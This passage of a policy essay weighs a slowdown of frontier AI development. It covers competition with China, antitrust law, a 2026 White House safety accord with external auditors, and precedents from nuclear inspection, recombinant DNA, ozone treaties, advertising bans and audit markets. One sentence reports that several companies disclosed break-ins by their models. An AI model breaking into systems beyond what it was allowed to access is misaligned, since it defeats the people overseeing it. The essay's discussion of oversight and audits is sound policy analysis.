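The Trump administration's main objection to a pause is competitiveness. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios quotes the Treasury as saying in September. Amodei partly agrees and considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to keep the export controls on chips while labs slow down.

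His own figures support that answer for a short delay but not for a long one. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay by every American lab would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead, a loss the country could accept. But the extra year or two that he would like for safety research is at least as long as the entire lead. American labs could take that much time and stay ahead only if Chinese labs slowed down too, because of an agreement, a shortage of chips or fewer American advances to copy. A long slowdown therefore requires the third step of his plan.

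For short delays, a better reply is that a lab's lead is worth little if a foreign government steals the model. One purpose of Anthropic's delay was to make theft harder, and six weeks of security work could preserve a lead of several months. A lead is also worth little if the developer can't control the model, because building it first would not give the country the advantage that the race was supposed to bring.

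### Should firms set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting companies control the remedy. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which benefits whoever is ahead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary of the article, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

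Karpf doubts the comparison with banking in particular. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. But bankers listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator working at a lab's invitation can report a problem but can't fine the lab, and may depend on the lab for continued access.

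Amodei replies that voluntary steps are a beginning. His first essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, and his second proposed a law. Such a law would answer much of the objection in principle, since labs would no longer be policing themselves, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if they helped write it. Karpf's criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's essay, which, according to 凤凰网, proposes no role for the government. Landymore finds it odd that Altman worries about the pace of AI while running one of the companies that set it, though the payoff table shows that his worry could be sincere.

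### What antitrust law allows

Labs that agree to slow down together could also violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 of the act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of many agreements, but they condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. If the leading labs agreed to release no new model before a certain date, a court might well treat that as a limit on output. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

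A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. Courts have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also agree to go slowly in ways that harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution.

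Encouragement from officials does not reliably protect companies from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, despite their argument that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. Similarly, a White House meeting would not by itself make an agreement between AI labs to limit training legal.

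Several kinds of cooperation are much safer:

- A lab can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, because one company's decision is not an agreement.
- Labs can jointly ask Congress for a law that limits all of them.
- They can share safety research and develop common tests, which courts would normally judge by weighing the benefits against any harm to competition.
- They can follow a limit that a law imposes on them.

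Combining the second and fourth is the obvious way to get a common rule. Labs can also pace themselves without an agreement if each watches the others and responds, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Courts generally allow competitors to react to one another, though private messages about release dates could turn lawful reactions into evidence of a conspiracy.

Some agreements between labs are hard to classify as either a safety standard or a limit on the speed of development. A rule that no model may be released until it passes a certain test resembles a product standard, but if the labs know that no model will pass for a year, it has the same effect as an agreed delay. Whether the government challenges an agreement may also depend on who is in power. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter exhaust limits than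 the Trump administration wanted. It closed the case some months later without taking action, but an investigation is expensive even for companies that have done nothing wrong.

Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between labs are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, and there are precedents for a temporary one. In 2020 the government used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic, under official supervision and with a defence against antitrust suits. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. All of these routes need help from a government that has so far opposed a slowdown, so the race between countries can block even voluntary agreements between labs.

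### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text the American Presidency Project has archived. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. No Chinese lab signed the accord, nor did Amazon or Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 commitments.

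The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control. It gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
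| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. It creates no new legal duty or penalty, though it includes a statement that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks presented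 it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Five of the six companies had already promised in 2023 to have outsiders test their models. The accord also covers a company's controls and gives directors a role. An auditor who reports to an independent committee is harder for a chief executive to ignore than one who reports to the research team. The December deadlines also make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, which was hard to tell under the earlier commitments.

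The audits could still be poor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation requirements, but the problem is real, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient auditor when there is no agreed standard for the audit.

Some of the accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, and he has said its proposals are similar. It came 17 days after his essay, but also after several companies had disclosed break-ins by their models, and it includes a request that companies prevent them. The accord omits his second step, a limit on the rate of progress. A lab could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as its computers allow, which is why Gan expects the accord not to change the speed of the race.

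## Industries that accepted limits despite competition

The White House accord sets no penalty for AI labs that ignore it. American nuclear utilities have inspected one another since 1980 under a system that has penalties, although no law requires the system. Biologists, chemical companies and cigarette makers have also accepted limits while competing. Some did so voluntarily, while others fought a limit for years and supported it once it would also bind their rivals.

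| Limit | Competition | Who could punish a defector | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer inspection of American nuclear plants, from 1980 | Weak, because most utilities were regional monopolies | Other utilities, their insurer and the federal regulator | None for the inspections, though the regulator could close a plant |
| Pause in some genetic engineering, 1974–75 | Strong for discoveries, with few products in sight | Colleagues | None |
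| Safety rules for genetic engineering, from 1976 | Strong for discoveries, then for patents and products | The government, by withdrawing research grants | A condition of federal grants, not binding on private companies |
| Cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1989 | Strong between American and European producers | Governments, through quotas and trade bans | A treaty and national laws |
| No cigarette advertising on American television, from 1971 | Strong for market share | The federal government | Federal law |

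### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but utilities feared that a second accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running reactors. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls the accident the industry's first significant wake-up call and lists problems with equipment, procedures, training and attitudes to safety.

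The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits self-regulation with much of the improvement that followed. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers and managers from other utilities. The team watches the staff at work and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but its president shows them to the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has a bad rating has to face people whose companies would also suffer from an accident there.

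The utilities also have a financial stake in each other's safety. They jointly own an insurance company that covers only INPO members and charges less for plants with good ratings. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at another plant if the damages exceed that plant's liability insurance.

Peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the operator, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept and played video games on duty. INPO then judged the company's recovery plan inadequate and took its criticism of senior management to the board. The chairman and the president left in 1988, and the plant restarted the next year. INPO probably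 helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this drop, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. But the NRC was not always thorough. The watchdog group POGO complained that the agency had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made.

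Nuclear utilities had little competitive reason to skimp on safety. Most were regional monopolies, and state commissions set their prices to cover approved costs. A utility in Georgia couldn't win customers in Pennsylvania by spending less on training, and it could usually recover the cost of better training from its own customers. It also lost nothing by teaching another utility to run a reactor well. A frontier AI lab, by contrast, may lose customers to a rival if it delays a model or shares a valuable method.

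Deregulation later partly tested how much the monopolies mattered. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate after these sales and improved on some measures. But a reactor earns money only while it runs, and a safe one tends to run more reliably, so the new owners mostly had a financial reason to keep their reactors safe. They also inherited oversight by INPO and the NRC. This established inspection system survived competition, but competing companies might never have built it themselves.

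Inspections didn't always overcome the pressure to keep a plant running, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. Lochbaum (2017) writes that only about a quarter of an inch remained. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor quickly.

### A pause in genetic engineering

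Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, and some feared they would accidentally create a dangerous germ. In a special session at a conference that June, biologists agreed that the risks needed closer attention, according to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from tumour viruses.

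As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause, although nobody had the power to punish them for breaking it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and several leading researchers had signed the request. The pause was also meant to be temporary, because the committee had called for a conference to decide what should follow. According to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), about 150 people, including representatives of companies and government agencies, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the most hazardous ones.

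This restraint was fully voluntary, but the scientists sacrificed little. It lasted seven months, covered a small part of biology and required nobody to give up an existing product. Each scientist could also expect the others to wait, so none had to fall behind.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar plan. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

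### The race to clone the insulin gene

The guidelines were less than a year old when a race to make human insulin in bacteria put them under pressure. At the time, manufacturers made insulin for diabetics from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. The winner could expect fame, patents and large sales. The main contenders were a team at Harvard under Walter Gilbert, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and scientists working with the start-up Genentech.

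To clone a gene, scientists insert it into a carrier such as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, which bacteria then copy. In early 1977 the UCSF team cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed these clones and started again with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. Five weeks later, on 23 May, the team announced its success without mentioning the breach. After the breach became public that autumn, other scientists questioned how the team had finished so quickly, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). A group at Harvard was taking much longer over similar experiments.

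The breach probably endangered nobody. The first plasmid, which the NIH certified in July, was safer than the one the team used instead. But the team had broken a rule while racing and had not disclosed it publicly, and the team kept its grants. The NIH was harsher in 1981, when it withdrew funding from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had given patients recombinant DNA without approval.

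The rules also influenced who won the race to make human insulin. Genentech's partners built the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, and the guidelines required less containment for synthetic DNA. Gilbert's team used human DNA, so it had to travel to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England in September 1978. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech's scientists had succeeded a few weeks earlier.

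Yi (2025) finds that by the late 1970s, complaints about how regulation and patenting affected scientific competition increasingly overshadowed worries about biosafety. According to Distillations, James Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", though he had signed the 1974 request for it. Congress debated several bills in 1977 but passed none, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

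Nobody is known to have fallen ill because of a recombinant organism in these experiments. This may mean that the rules worked or the danger was always small. Better evidence of restraint is that Gilbert's team crossed the Atlantic to comply with a rule while it was losing a race. The team depended on public money that it could have lost by breaking the rules, whereas AI labs get most of their money from investors and customers.

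### Why DuPont asked for a treaty

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious danger. Meanwhile, it opposed regulation, arguing that the science was uncertain and the cost to the economy would be large.

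American consumers soon began to avoid CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, cite an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone. This also left them with more factories than they needed, which held down prices for over a decade. DuPont therefore had some basis for objecting that further American limits would hurt its competitiveness. From 1980 to 1986, the company insisted that any new controls should be international (Smith, 1998).

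British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported a worldwide limit under a United Nations agreement, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It still said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard.

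Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also stood to gain. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and Smith puts the after-tax operating profit at only 3% of sales in the early 1980s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were freely available. A worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes, whereas a limit on American producers alone would help their European rivals. DuPont also expected stricter American rules if industry did nothing.

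DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. The ozone hole did change the evidence, so both their explanation and the commercial one may be partly right. The company's research budget supports the commercial explanation. According to Smith, DuPont spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s and raised that spending to its normal level for research only in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty.

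CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales. A limit on frontier models would restrict the main business of labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and would not obviously give them a more profitable product to sell instead.

### What the Montreal Protocol changed

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. The European Community had preferred to wait for more evidence. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) attributes Britain's caution to concern for its own CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

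Sunstein also reproduces official estimates of the treaty's value to the United States. The cuts would cost the country $21 billion. They would bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and about $3.6 trillion if the others did. The country as a whole was therefore better off cutting whether or not its rivals did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont was closer to one, because it would lose sales by cutting alone and did not bear the cost of the cancers.

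The United States had led on ozone, but the Kyoto Protocol on climate change offered it a much worse deal, with high expected costs and low expected benefits. In 1997 the Senate unanimously opposed any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. This time, the government accepted the objection that limits would make the country less competitive.

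The Montreal Protocol removed most of the incentive to undercut rivals in the CFC market. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave each producer a quota based on its 1986 output, so a company could not expand by selling CFCs more cheaply than its rivals. Countries could not gain much by staying out of the treaty either, because it banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits this ban with eliminating the competitive advantage of outsiders.

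Suppose a country outside the Montreal Protocol can make CFCs for $1 a kilogram, while shortages push the price in member countries to $3. Without a trade ban, its producers would expand as members cut back. With the ban, they can sell only at home and to other non-members, and they lose another market each time a country joins. Staying out may be profitable when few countries belong but not when most do, much as in the stag hunt of game theory. Members also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and later set up a fund to help them cover the cost. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

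American negotiators worried that the treaty might have few members in its early years. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that, shortly before the signing, they asked that it take effect only once countries with about 90% of world production had approved it. The final text set an easier condition, requiring approval by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

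In March 1988 DuPont went further than the treaty by promising to phase out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* quotes an environmental lawyer as saying that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all". The promise was voluntary, but governments had already signed the treaty, which would limit DuPont's competitors from 1989, and new evidence had made stricter limits likely. DuPont kept producing CFCs into the 1990s, arguing that customers and governments still needed them.

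The change did not go entirely as DuPont had planned. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped needing to clean them, so DuPont lost its most profitable remaining market for CFCs. Congress also taxed CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that the tax captured some of the windfall that producers would otherwise have gained from limits on supply. The tax was easier to impose because a common rule limited foreign producers too.

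Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest on record, but it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels, NOAA (2026) reported. The ozone layer over Antarctica is expected to recover around 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

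Some producers have cheated. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. The treaty also exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that little would escape. Leaks from this use could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*. Scientists can detect both the cheating and the leaks by sampling the air, but no similar measurement would reveal a secret AI training run.

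### Why cigarette companies left television

American cigarette companies spent most of their advertising money on television in the 1960s, largely to win customers from one another. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising stimulated competition before the ban but had no significant effect on total demand before or after it.

Suppose two cigarette companies each spend $50 million a year on television advertising, and either would lose $80 million in profit to its rival if it stopped alone. Counting the $50 million saved, it would be $30 million worse off. If both stopped, each would save $50 million without losing customers to the other. Cigarette companies had adopted a voluntary code in the mid-1960s that restricted advertising aimed at young people, but it did little to change their main advertising and left them free to outspend one another.

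Government action then made television advertising less attractive to cigarette companies. From 1967, stations that carried cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast anti-smoking messages, roughly one for every three advertisements, according to *Tobacco on Television* (Baker, 2004). According to an article from the Cato Institute, cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970. If only one company had stopped advertising on television, these messages would still have hurt it, because its rivals' advertisements would have kept them on the air.

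In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, told Congress that the cigarette companies were willing to stop advertising on television and radio together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead passed a ban on these ads, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It took effect on 2 January 1971, which let the companies advertise during the New Year's Day football games. Antitrust law is also an obstacle for AI labs that want to slow down together.

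According to Mother Jones, Cullman saw that a ban would protect established companies, because new brands would be too expensive to launch without television. The industry also won softer warning labels and a clause that pre-empted some state action. The Supreme Court later held that the clause blocked some lawsuits by smokers but not others. Broadcasters had more to lose, an estimated $220 million a year, or about 7.5% of their advertising revenue, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

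Cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The ban covered only broadcasting, so the companies competed through newspapers, magazines and promotions instead, and by 1975 they were spending $491 million.

EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* notes that cigarette sales rose after the ban. One likely reason is that stations no longer had to balance cigarette advertisements with messages against smoking, so most of those messages disappeared too. Other influences on smoking were also changing, so the rise does not prove that the ban increased sales. But the ban applied to all the companies, and it cut their costs at first without reducing their sales.

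Competition had sometimes given smokers useful information. Before the Federal Trade Commission restricted health claims, smaller companies tried to win customers with blunt advertisements about the effects of smoking, according to another article from the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation. These advertisements hurt the industry. Competition also encouraged companies to redesign their cigarettes when medical experts recommended changes, but many of the new designs, including filtered cigarettes, protected smokers much less than they believed, so this was at best a weak race to the top. Still, an agreement that stops companies from attacking one another's products can keep customers from learning about a danger that all the products share.

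## Industries where competition weakened self-imposed limits

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, without a legal ban like the one cigarette companies later asked for. In 1996 one large company broke the television ban, and the rest of the industry abandoned it within months.

### The distillers' broadcasting ban

The distillers' voluntary ban on broadcast advertising was a concession to people angered by the end of Prohibition, according to the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998). The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, however, found no documented history of the decision. Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and made no such promise. The ban therefore stopped distillers from using television to compete with one another, but brewers could still advertise there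 to win distillers' customers.

In 1995 brewers spent $626 million on television advertising alone, while distillers spent $227.6 million in all media, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Between 1970 and 1995 the distillers' share of the American alcohol market fell from 44% to 29%, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%. It is unclear how much of this shift came from the distillers' voluntary ban on television advertising. Analysts also blamed healthier habits, drink-driving laws and a taste for weaker drinks. Whiskey accounted for most of the lost sales, while vodka, rum and tequila gained ground under the same ban.

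In late 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, set out a plan in a 27-page memorandum to begin advertising quietly on cable and local stations. They would not announce that they were abandoning the industry's self-imposed ban on television advertising. A whiskey advertisement ran during an equestrian event on cable in March 1996 and on a Texas station in June, as the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported. Domecq had already broken the ban by advertising brandy on Spanish-language television for years, but few people had objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*.

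Two more distillers soon followed Seagram. On 7 November the trade association's policy board, whose eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to end the voluntary ban. The association wanted the same freedom to advertise as brewers and winemakers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Liquor Industry Falls Off Wagon*. A federal ban on spirits advertising had also become less likely to survive in court, because in May the Supreme Court had struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices.

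President Bill Clinton urged the distillers to "get back on the ban", but the federal broadcasting regulator split two to two on whether to investigate. ABC, CBS and Fox did more to limit spirits advertisements by refusing to carry them, and broadcasters had reason to fear that a political backlash would spread to beer advertising. Seagram's advertisements still reached 51 local television markets and 119 radio markets within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). According to RCFP, a press-freedom group, NBC agreed to carry spirits advertising in December 2001 but dropped the plan a few months later under pressure from Congress.

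In 1997 distillers proposed a common advertising code for spirits, beer and wine. The brewers' association did not support it, and brewers had little to gain from it. A pledge among American AI labs could have a similar weakness if customers can switch to a Chinese model whose developer has made no such promise.

### A chemical safety programme without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association made a condition of membership in 1989. By then the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry was falling towards 14%, from 30% in 1980. By 2000 the industry had adopted versions of the programme in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

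Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

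King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and product type, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

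Companies that polluted heavily for their size and products were more likely to be members of the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of cutting emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership to hide poor performance, because outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one.

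The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies outside it.

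The programme also covered accidents, and the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later estimated that membership cut a plant's accident rate by about two thirds. An accident can shut a plant and injure its staff, so companies have a stronger interest in preventing accidents than in reducing routine emissions, which mostly affect other people.

King and Lenox's study shows what happened when nobody punished companies for doing little. It did not measure competition, so it doesn't show whether companies with more rivals did less.

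The association later added outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It then required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credits research by King and Lenox with helping bring about such changes. Certification makes it harder for a company to adopt the programme only on paper. But the auditor, who is paid by the company, confirms that the company has procedures for reducing pollution, not that pollution has fallen.

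### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. Investors rely on their grades to judge how likely a bond's borrower is to repay, but the borrower usually pays for the grade and wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, then expanded through mergers, and its share of bond ratings in the typical industry grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

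*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines whether the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave between 1995 and 2006 became less reliable in industries where Fitch grew faster.

| Test | Data | Result where Fitch had a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Were ratings higher? | 19,630 yearly company ratings | A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for between one in nine and one in five companies |
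| Did ratings match the interest that investors demanded? | About 111,000 bond trades | The link was about a third weaker |
| Did ratings predict default within three years? | 18,707 yearly observations of companies | Companies with low ratings were 2.2 times as likely to default as those with high ratings, compared with 7.7 times where Fitch's share was small |

The last two results compare industries where Fitch had 31% of ratings with industries where it had 13%. If ratings contained no information, low-rated and high-rated companies would default equally often, so a fall from 7.7 to 2.2 is a large loss of information. The estimate is rough because the data included only 186 defaults.

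Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened rating agencies' concern for their reputations. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $1 million by inflating a rating, with a 20% chance that investors find out and stop trusting it. If it would then lose $10 million in future profits, the average loss is $2 million, so it stays honest. If a new rival reduces those future profits to $4 million, the average loss is only $800,000, so it inflates the rating.

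Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already rising for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had followed booming industries or those where defaults were hard to predict. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share between 2000 and 2016, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. It also reports that stricter regulation of the agencies made them less inclined to inflate ratings.

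### Garages that test their customers' cars

Car emissions tests provide far more data. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests and sets the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth much more to a garage than the test fee of $11 or $27.

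*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. On average, 7% of cars failed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised its pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so the station passed roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Pass rates could be higher in crowded areas for innocent reasons, such as better-maintained cars. Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, and several further patterns point to cheating:

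- Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby rivals at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose.
- Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect for newer cars.
- New stations, which needed to win customers, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did.

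The researchers inferred the cheating from these patterns rather than observing it. Fraud was illegal throughout, and in 2010 state officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences. The risk of being caught evidently did not deter every garage. Stricter testing did more to prevent cheating, since competition had little effect on cars for which the rules left less room for manipulation.

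Competition does not always encourage misconduct. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises research which found that firms facing more competition spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. After misconduct, firms lost ground to rivals, but the loss was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. The effect of competition may depend on who is harmed. Customers who dislike a company's conduct can leave, but a driver whose polluting car passes an emissions test benefits from the leniency and has a reason to return to the same tester.

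### Audits that AI labs pay for

Under the White House accord, each lab chooses and pays its own auditor, as drivers do with garages and borrowers do with rating agencies. If many firms compete for this work, an auditor known to be strict may lose clients. The studies of ratings and garages examined competition among the agencies and garages themselves, so they do not show how competition among labs would affect audits. But a lab in a hurry would presumably value a lenient auditor more.

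AI audits also resemble credit ratings because mistakes in both can take years to come to light. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose forecasts other researchers had found to improve with competition. Investors pay for analysts' work indirectly, and it soon becomes clear whether a forecast was right. An AI auditor is paid by the lab rather than the public, and one who approves weak controls may never be proved wrong if no disaster happens.

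A government can change who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the quality of an AI lab's safety controls.

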